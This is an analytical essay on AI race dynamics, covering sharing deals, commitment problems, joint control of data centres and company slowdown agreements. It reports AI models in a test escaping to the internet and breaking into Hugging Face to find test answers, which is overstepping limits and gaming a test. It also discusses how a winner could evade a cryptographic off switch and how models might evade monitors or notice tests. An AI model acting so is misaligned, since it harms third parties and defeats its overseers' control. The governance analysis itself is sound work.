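Michel Justen applied a similar distinction to American policy in *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024). He called it benefit-sharing when a state passes on gains from AI without much change in the balance of power, and power-sharing when the gift makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver. He admitted that the line is blurry, since a large enough payment that the giver can't take back is also a source of power. Justen doubted that the United States could persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI by offering benefits alone, because China might worry that the United States would later break the deal, keep the technology to itself and leave China with little in return.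 If tensions were high, China might even prefer to attack American data centres first.

The forms of influence Justen lists include a say in how developers test their most advanced systems, places for foreign scientists in joint safety research, rights to take part in decisions about whether to build or use a system, and promises not to build certain offensive abilities. Some forms, such as regular briefings on progress, are easy to grant but give the recipient little control. A real veto gives the recipient a lot of control, but it is a much bigger concession than money because the winner can no longer act alone.

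How hard it is to share influence depends on what states need to feel safe. If defending a country is easier than attacking it, each state needs only enough power to protect itself, and its demand for power levels off like the demand for wealth in the table's last row. If attack is easier, each state feels safe only when it has more power than its rival. Drexler claimed that defence can be stable even when one side has far more resources, but he deferred the argument. Bostrom raised the opposite possibility in his slides, that some future technology makes attack much easier than defence. Nobody knows which is right, and the answer matters more for rival states than the exact size of anyone's financial share.

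### Sharing between countries

Most recent work on sharing is about countries that aren't leading the race. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) examines why leading states might share with others and what they could share. It identifies three motives in existing proposals: speeding up growth in poorer countries, making those countries less dependent on foreign technology, and advancing the leading states' interests or securing international agreements on safety.

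Poorer countries have reason to want the gains from AI to be shared. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems, so the gains are likely to go to a small part of the world's population. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many countries not developing frontier AI will join an agreement on AI only if it also covers how to distribute the benefits.

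Sharing with these countries could help in two ways, though it doesn't directly ease the pressure on the companies and states already at the front. A country that expects a reliable share of the gains has less reason to start a risky project of its own, which keeps the number of competitors down. Leading states could also offer benefits to countries that accept safety rules. Dennis and colleagues compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers.

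They were more cautious about sharing with competitors. If the United States became extremely dominant in AI, they thought it might offer rivals limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. But they expected this to be politically harder and more dangerous than sharing with poorer countries. Sharing with competitors would also do the most to reduce enmity between the leading states.

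A country that wants to share its gains can give away money, access to AI systems, or the resources for building them, such as chips, data, algorithms and trained people. Money is the most flexible. Access can be worth little without other help. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model through its developer's paid service cost about $18 a month at the time, or about 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's population also lacked reliable internet access.

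Development resources increase a country's independence the most, but they can also intensify the race. Dennis and colleagues, citing Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, warned that technology that brings a distant follower closer to the leader may draw it into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

In the 2013 model with public capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. If a gift of technology halves both, safety does not change. The gift improves safety only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. A gift of money is less likely to reduce the lead, though the recipient could still spend it on chips.

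Justen suggested ways to share access without giving away the lead. The United States could offer systems that are good only in particular fields such as medicine, or general-purpose ones that are one to three generations old. It could filter their answers, monitor their use, limit their speed and keep the ability to switch them off. He also imagined giving rivals defensive technology in return for a promise to stop some dangerous development and not to steal the leader's models. The leader would then have more time for safety work.

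Each of these restrictions makes the gift less dangerous to the giver, but also less valuable to the recipient. A system that the United States can switch off during a dispute does little to make China feel secure. For this reason, Dennis and colleagues worried that sharing could become a tool of coercion. A country that plans around foreign AI and then loses access could be worse off than if it had never had it.

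Deliberate sharing may be unnecessary if cheap AI will spread through ordinary trade. In that case, losing the race would still be fairly comfortable, so developers would have less reason to hurry. They hurry anyway, which suggests that they don't expect this, or that they want something other than the goods and services that trade would bring them.

Rich countries' record on foreign aid is not encouraging. The United Nations has long asked them to spend 0.7% of national income on it. In 2023, only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, exceeded that target. The 0.1% in Bostrom and colleagues' example is a seventh of the target. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know that the winner will pay at all, and the payments that would least help the rival catch up start only after the race is over.

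## How a promise to share could be made believable

A developer that stops competing in return for a share of the gains gives up its chance of winning now and receives its share later, if at all. By then the winner may be strong enough to ignore its claim. Both sides can foresee this, so the deal may fail even if the leader sincerely intends to share.

### The commitment problem

Suppose two developers are racing for a prize worth 100 units. Each has an even chance of winning, but their haste creates a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so each expects 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30 units. One offers the other 40 units to stand aside. Without a rival, the first developer could take its time, avoid the disaster and keep the remaining 60 units, so both would be better off than if they raced.

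In the second stage, the developer has won and has to decide whether to hand over the promised share. If the other developer can no longer do anything about a broken promise, a selfish winner keeps all 100 units. The other developer foresees this, expects nothing from the deal and keeps racing, so each is back to 30 units.

A developer doesn't have to be certain that the leader will keep its promise. If offered 40 units, it should accept if it thinks the chance of receiving them is above 75%. A larger offer lowers this threshold, but a leader that intends to keep its promise won't offer more than 70 units, because above that it would do better by racing. The other developer should accept an offer of 70 if it is at least 43% confident of receiving the units. If it is less confident than that, no offer the leader intends to honor will be large enough to persuade it.

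The loser might also keep some way of punishing the winner. If the loser can still destroy more than 40 units of the winner's wealth, withholding 40 would leave the winner worse off. A guarantee therefore works only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain and a superintelligence can't help the winner avoid that penalty.

Political scientists call this the commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers was that a rising state can't commit to not demanding more later, so its declining rival may attack now, even though it would accept the present terms if it were sure they would last.

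Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that bargains fail when the shift in power is large and fast. The rising state could in principle compensate its rival in advance, but it doesn't yet have the gains that its future power will bring. In the example, a developer that expects nothing later needs 30 units up front, so a leader with only 5 units before it wins can't offer enough.

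If power shifted slowly, the leader could keep its promise in stages, and the other developer could start racing again the first time the leader failed to deliver. Superintelligence may not leave time for this. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build it might quickly automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The article calls this speculative, but if it's right, the project alone would decide whether to give any power back. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about a similar scenario, in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI systems run on.

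Bostrom and colleagues mentioned that one possible response to catastrophic failures of coordination is to favour paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary. Such an actor might keep the peace very well, but nobody could hold it to the promises it made before it gained that advantage.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give away a meaningful part of their profits if these ever become enormous. It suggested a rough threshold of annual pre-tax profits of at least 1% of the world's economic output. At the 2017 figure of $81 trillion, that is $810 billion a year, more than any company has ever earned.

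The amount a company owes depends on its profits as a share of world output, with marginal rates like those of an income tax. Suppose, as an invented example, that the rate is 20% on all profits above the threshold. A company that makes $2 trillion would owe 20% of the $1.19 trillion above the threshold, which is $238 billion, or 12% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues also wanted companies to owe small amounts as they approach the threshold, partly for legal reasons.

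The other party to the contract is a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money, spends it for the common good, and can sue if the company doesn't pay. American directors have a duty to act in their company's interests, but O'Keefe and colleagues argued that they can still sign. The clause's expected cost is low because a windfall is so unlikely, and it could improve the company's relations with its employees, customers and governments.

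This legal argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, because a board that expects superintelligence within a few years would be giving up money it expects the company to make. The clause is therefore easiest to adopt when few people take the prospect of a windfall seriously. Bostrom's early deals between governments had the same difficulty.

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to deal with unemployment and inequality. Spending money on the world's poor does little to slow a race unless rival developers care about the poor. But the clause can benefit people in rival countries more easily than a tax can, because taxes mostly benefit citizens of the country that collects them.

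Courts would have to enforce the clause, so it should work reasonably well against a company that is still weaker than its government. Even then, a company might avoid paying by moving profits to an affiliate that never signed. A winner that uses its AI to gain power but sells little might never report a windfall. If the winner is a government, it's hard to see which court could make it pay. O'Keefe and colleagues described the clause as far from sufficient on its own.

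### Shares in the winner

Rivals could also buy a stake in AGI before anyone has developed it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and let people and governments worldwide invest in them. In its most detailed example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", develops AGI. Even strategic rivals of the United States may buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. Some shares carry extra votes, and the company could reserve those for citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI. The American government promises not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell.

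Bostrom thinks this could be more believable than a new kind of treaty because it relies on property rights, which courts and governments already protect. A government that seized the company would also take wealth from powerful people at home, who would have a personal reason to resist. He compares this to how multinationals bring in prominent local families as co-investors before building something expensive in a country with an unreliable legal system.

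Ownership would be very unequal, but Bostrom argues that a nationalised project would be even more unequal, since an American one would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality on which 1 means that one person owns everything. He puts it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, and it would be about 0.96 for a project shared equally among Americans only.

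The race model gives a rough idea of how much a 20% stake would help. Suppose two hostile states each own 20% of the other's leading company, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. With *µ* = 0.5, as before, the risk of disaster falls only from 75% to 67% if the states value wealth in proportion to the amount. If extra wealth soon matters little to them, the risk falls to zero. Investors can also buy shares in every leading company, and then they should care much less which one wins.

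However, states want more than dividends. Bostrom concedes that China might keep its own project even if it owned a lot of AGI Corp and trusted the United States to respect its shares. The American government might refuse to let the company sell China its best systems because it feared their military uses. He expects foreign shareholdings to make rival projects somewhat smaller or less urgent. They might lead a rival to step back altogether if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous. Other countries may also dislike most of the tax revenue going to the host country.

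Shareholders depend on others to honour their shares. The host government has the best opportunity to seize the company, and its national security argument for doing so would be strongest as the company succeeded. Huge profits and few employees would make the company an even more tempting target. A company that became strong enough to defy its government could also defy its shareholders. Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and thinks governance may need fundamental changes after that.

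Companies are already moving partway in this direction. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported that Anthropic was about to start trading on the Nasdaq, while OpenAI had ruled out going public in 2026, citing safety concerns. But an ordinary stock market listing includes no special promise by the American government to protect foreign owners.

### Control that nobody holds alone

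Selling shares still leaves the computers within one government's reach. Joint control is meant to prevent any party from using the system without the others' consent.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends a project modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global network of communications satellites. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a board seat, with votes weighted by its stake. The paper suggests that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

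Intelsat is a partly encouraging precedent. Bostrom explains that the United States dominated it at first, but other members gained power over time, and certain decisions required supermajorities. However, Intelsat never had a monopoly, since the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival system called Intersputnik. A joint AGI project would not end the race unless its members also closed their own projects and banned private ones. In 2025, Bostrom thought the United States and China were a long way from agreeing to this.

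Voting rights alone also wouldn't stop the host from sending soldiers to the data centres. Bostrom suggests placing some of the data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the host broke the deal. He also describes a remote off switch. Each of *M* countries has a cryptographic key, which it uses to sign messages that it regularly sends to the data centres. The data centres keep running only as long as messages arrive from at least *N* countries.

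With nine countries and *N* = 4, the data centres keep running if five countries stop sending messages, and shut down if six do. No country could stop the project by itself, but two thirds of them together could halt it until the host respected their rights.

This gives the losers a way to punish a winner in the second stage. The threat is fairly believable because they can reverse a shutdown, so it would harm them much less than destroying the data centres would. The arrangement also creates a new commitment problem, since any six countries could threaten a shutdown to demand more than the deal gave them.

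The switch is useful only while the winner needs those particular data centres. The host could secretly build other data centres and copy the system onto them, or ask the system to find a flaw in the switch. The countries with keys would have to notice before the host succeeded. So they would need to keep track of every large collection of advanced chips, which is one of the hardest parts of verifying a treaty.

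### Promises made before anyone is ahead

A deal is easiest to sign while nobody knows who will win. If the two developers in the example agree at the start that whoever wins will give the other 40 units, they can toss a coin to decide who stands aside. Each then expects 50 units, compared with 30 from racing. But signing early doesn't change how much the winner would gain by breaking the deal later.

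An early start does help with guarantees that take time to set up, such as share ownership or data centres in several countries. The commenter in *Superintelligence 28* who doubted that winners would share saw hope only in an early collaboration so closely intertwined that no party could cheat and take the prize for itself.

A bare promise has a different problem. Whoever made it may drop it long before anyone wins the race. OpenAI made two well-known early promises, one to its rivals and one about its profits.

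### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

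This is an unusually direct way to give a leader time to spare. If a leader could rely on its nearest rivals to stop and help, it could pause without being overtaken by them. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to qualify, and no rival was a party to the promise.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, but its charter survived. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), a critical newsletter article, found the charter's definition of AGI still in place that September. However, Altman (2026) left the promise to assist out of *Our principles*, a new statement of how OpenAI works. He wrote only that OpenAI expected to sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step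 aside. This is a natural reading, but Altman didn't say he was withdrawing the promise, even though he committed in the same document to being transparent about changes to the company's principles. So OpenAI has never clearly repealed the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

The trigger may already have occurred. Tech Trenches quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcoming the "AGI era" on 3 September 2026 and saying he thought AGI had arrived. If he is right, AGI was less than two years away from September 2024 onwards. Since the leading companies kept overtaking one another, several of OpenAI's rivals probably also had a better-than-even chance of building it within two years, yet OpenAI kept competing with all of them.

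OpenAI could reply that none of its rivals was clearly ahead, since the charter requires the other project to come close "before we do". If the lead keeps changing, there may never be an obvious moment to step aside. OpenAI could also reply that it couldn't tell which rivals were careful. According to TheWrap, when an interviewer asked Altman about Anthropic's safety practices, he answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." A promise to help only safe rivals is worth little if the companies don't know enough about each other to tell who is safe.

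Antitrust law is another obstacle, since it exists partly to prevent competitors from agreeing not to compete. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action may deter companies from working together on safety even if the fear is unfounded. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a class action that accuses four leading developers of agreeing to slow down and relies almost entirely on their public statements. This is a problem for companies because a promise has to be public to reassure many rivals.

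### OpenAI's limit on profits

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, Microsoft initially invested $1 billion and was promised up to 100 times that amount, or $100 billion, from future profits. Any profits above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit. Like the windfall clause, this arrangement would matter only if the company became extraordinarily successful.

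OpenAI came under pressure to drop the limits when it needed more money. In late 2024, investors put in another $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more ordinary company with no caps on profits. In October 2025, OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed it to restructure. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares in the new company.

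Suppose, as an invented example, that the investors' limits had added up to $1.5 trillion. If the company made $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old arrangement, but would get $250 billion with a quarter of the shares. If the company made $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $2.5 trillion instead of $8.5 trillion. The two arrangements give it the same amount if the company makes $2 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gains from the change if OpenAI is moderately successful and loses most if OpenAI makes enormous profits, which is the case the limits were meant for.

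The Foundation still formally controls the company and could insist on further sharing. But critics on the website *OpenAI Report Card* point out that nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board. Most of the people who are supposed to put the mission first are therefore also responsible for the company's commercial success.

OpenAI also renegotiated a promise to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until it reached AGI. According to Tech Trenches, the two companies agreed in April 2026 that the payments would instead run until 2030, regardless of technological progress.

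To change the limits, OpenAI needed the consent of investors, officials and business partners, but not a decisive strategic advantage. The wider public, which the limits were meant to benefit, had no direct say. The episode is a warning about any promise that the parties can amend among themselves, since they are most likely to want to amend it when it is about to cost them a lot. The investors' condition also shows how competition can weaken a promise to share, because a developer that needs money to keep up with its rivals is in a poor position to refuse.

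### Could AI enforce the bargain?

The courts and foreign governments in these proposals may all be weaker than a winner with superintelligence. One possible solution is to build the bargain into the superintelligence. The parties would agree on terms before anyone had finished the system. They would then train it to carry out those terms, including payments to the losers, and to refuse any order to break them, so that the winner could not use it to cheat.

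For this to work, developers would have to know how to make an AI follow written terms reliably for decades, even in circumstances nobody foresaw and against its operators' wishes. That is a large part of the safety problem. If developers learn how to do it only after most of the safety work is finished, that will be too late to persuade a rival to wait while they do that work.

The losers would also need to check that the winner had trained the system this way and hadn't hidden an exception. They could take part in the training, but then they would learn much of what the winner knows, which could shorten its lead. The winner would also have to be prevented from retraining the system or building another one without the terms. Preventing both would probably require joint control over the computers, so built-in terms would add to the off switch rather than replace it.

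A system that successfully refuses all later orders to change the terms would also make any mistake in them permanent. The parties could allow changes that two thirds of them approve, but that majority might then change the terms in ways that harm the rest.

A less ambitious option is to use AI as an inspector. Two rivals could agree on a system that reads the leader's confidential records and reports only whether the leader is keeping the deal. This might work with much weaker AI. It would be most useful before anyone has won, because afterwards the losers might learn of cheating but be unable to respond.

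### If the winner wants to break its word

The guarantees fail in different ways against a winner that is determined to cheat:

| Guarantee | Who enforces it | How the winner could escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public promise | Staff and public opinion | Reinterpret it or drop it |
| Windfall clause | Courts | Take its gains as power instead of profit, or defy the courts |
| Shares | Courts and the host government | Seize the company, or ignore its shareholders |
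| Keys to the data centres | Other governments | Run the system somewhere else |
| Terms built into the AI | The AI itself | Retrain it, or build another |

Whether a promise to share holds depends largely on who wins. If a company wins and its government remains stronger than it, the windfall clause and foreign shareholdings could survive, provided the government wants them to. If a government wins, they survive only as long as it chooses to respect them. The keys might still restrain a government that depended on the shared data centres, but not one with a full decisive strategic advantage and its own computers. Only terms built into the AI could restrain that government, and nobody yet knows how to make them reliable. It would be safer to set up joint control early enough that no single party reaches this position.

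A sufficiently rich winner might also keep a promise to share because doing so would cost almost nothing. Bostrom thinks it plausible that at least one major investor in today's leading AI companies is slightly generous. But he also notes that people and states may behave differently once AI has transformed the world, and that the prospect of such wealth may seem too unreal beforehand to calm anyone down.

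It is reasonable to expect some money from goodwill of this kind, but much less reasonable to expect security, because a winner that leaves its rivals able to defend themselves gives up some of its power, however rich it is.

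## Agreements between companies to slow down

An agreement to slow down is easier to enforce than a promise to share the gains, as long as companies notice violations in time. If one company breaks the agreement, the others can speed up again, because the race is still on. A promise to share the gains only takes effect after the race, when the winner may be too powerful for anyone to enforce it.

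*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off cooperating, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest, so cooperation is stable only if something changes that belief.

Suppose two companies each get 60 units if both slow down and 30 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 10 and the other gets 70. Each then does better by racing, whatever the other does. Now suppose a company that cheats is soon caught and its rival speeds up again, so the cheater gets only 50. A company now does better by slowing down, but only if it is at least 67% confident that its rival will do the same. If early detection also limits the honest company's loss, so that it gets 25 instead of 10, it needs to be only 33% confident.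 Catching cheaters quickly therefore makes cheating less profitable and also reduces the risk of trusting a rival.

### What an agreement needs

An agreement has to cover every company that could take the lead while it lasts. A company that is a year behind could be left out of a three-month slowdown, but not a two-year one. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions.

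The companies must also agree on what triggers the slowdown, what ends it and who decides. A promise to slow down "if things get dangerous" restrains nobody, because a company that wants to continue can always argue that its system isn't dangerous yet.

Finally, breaking the agreement has to cost a company more than it gains. As a rough estimate from Gan's model, a month's head start is worth about 2.5% of a company's expected payoff, so a company that secretly gets six months ahead gains about 15%. OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). For a company of that size, 15% is about $210 billion. If its rivals notice after one month, the gain is about $35 billion. Companies are unlikely to sign a contract with a $210 billion fine, so an agreement has to rely mainly on quick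 detection.

### Asking for the option to slow down

Anthropic's June essay was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet, but that AI was already speeding up AI development. The company worried that rare misbehaviour in today's models could compound as those models build the next ones. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted the essay's conclusion that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

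Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It would not have to act on this until someone works out how to verify a pause. But the statement is more useful than a general appeal, because rivals can see from it what they would have to do. Felstead contrasts the statement with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would.

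The Internet Governance Project (2026), a critic of Anthropic's essay, has published research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous AI. If it is right, there is less need for an emergency brake. By the end of July, however, much weaker systems had broken into another company during a test. OpenAI was testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could exploit software flaws. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the models used an unknown flaw to get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach made OpenAI pause its training, and that Altman said developers might have to pace AI to give society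 time to adapt.

That month, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to control the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

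Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory climate. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay a model.

The vagueness also allowed people who disagree about what should happen next to sign the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the effort could work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. The Decoder noted doubts from two other signatories. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more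 harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The statement is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies feel the competitive pressure, but much weaker evidence that they would support any particular limit.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for the timing. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet.

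He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and he believed an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. This is close to Bostrom's argument for pausing late instead of early.

Amodei's plan has three steps:

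- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
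- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, at one of several levels of ambition.

The evaluators make it possible to check whether companies keep to the limits. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes how the limits might work as checkpoints. When a model reaches a certain level of capability, its developer would have to show evidence of specific safety properties before going further. A company that can produce the evidence quickly would lose little time, so checkpoints, unlike a fixed speed limit, reward faster safety work.

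AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reported the replies. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because precautions such as monitoring have significant costs, and that competitive pressure on America didn't justify recklessness. His idea is weaker than Amodei's, because if each company slows down only as much as its own precautions require, the company with the fewest precautions still goes fastest. Musk also said development needed to slow down. President Trump objected, and his administration has long preferred light regulation, hoping to stay ahead of China.

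Others doubted the plan would work. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the coordination it needs "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution pointed out that until companies make their commitments firm and public, they control what the auditors do. Some critics also suspected the companies' motives.

### The White House accord

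On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine lists the four layers of controls that companies building frontier models should have:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
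- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but it does not rule out later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

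The accord lacks most of what a slowdown agreement needs. It covers the main American developers but no Chinese ones, and it contains no limit on speed and no penalties. The auditors could discover a failure, but Gan points out that companies don't have to publish what the auditors find, so rivals may never learn of it.

The accord may still improve safety. According to Basu, The New York Times revealed on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the people running the controls might have acted on those warnings. The outside auditors could also check compliance with a speed limit, if the companies ever agree on one.

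### What the companies have done since

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers go faster.

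This shows how competition gets in the way of checking. Rivals don't need to see Anthropic's methods, so an agreement can allow some secrecy, but they need to know that the evaluator can report a breach without the company's permission. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, which is better than nothing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks it is good that the companies are letting evaluators in, but that they are not giving them the full access they promised, in order to hide intellectual property.

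*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines possible legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. Regulators could hold back models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. A separate speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers stopping altogether infeasible and undesirable.

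La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that Anthropic also took some steps alone. It postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its security and alignment work. It moved more than 100 employees from its main capability teams to safety and alignment. It now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the next one.

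The six-week delay is a clearer case of restraint than most earlier ones. Anthropic said that no security incident had caused it, and the company had close rivals at the time. But six weeks is short compared with the six months in Bostrom's example. Anthropic can probably wait that long without losing its place, so the delay doesn't show that a company would accept one that put it behind. In Gan's model, restraint by one company achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

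### What a limit could measure

Companies could agree to limit training compute, which depends on large numbers of chips that outsiders can count. But a fixed limit would allow more capable models over time, because better methods get more capability out of the same chips. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier, so a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would not have restricted those models. As an invented example, if methods became four times as efficient every year, then after two years a fixed limit would allow a model that would take 16 times the limit to build today.

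Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model still is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

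On OpenAI's own test data, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit that none of them will cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

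The main advantage of basing the limit on a model's loss is that it doesn't require knowing which abilities to test for. Ordinary tests soon become too easy, and a limit based on them might miss an ability that nobody had thought of. Developers can also forecast the loss, so they could tell whether a model would cross the limit before training it.

But the loss misses everything that a model learns later, in reinforcement learning, where developers reward it for solving problems and behaving well. Pachocki acknowledged that reasoning step by step makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures that Kaplan used to make the same point:

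| OpenAI model | Loss after first stage of training | Score on a capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 on the loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is much more capable. thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on it would have missed most of OpenAI's progress.

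Kaplan also objected that developers can shift the number by changing the training data or the format of the test, and that a limit on the loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. The companies' figures aren't comparable, since each company measures the loss on its own code. Kaplan would combine several measures, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

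Measuring capability directly is also difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the abilities that matter most to recursive self-improvement are becoming harder to measure. Pachocki also expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them.

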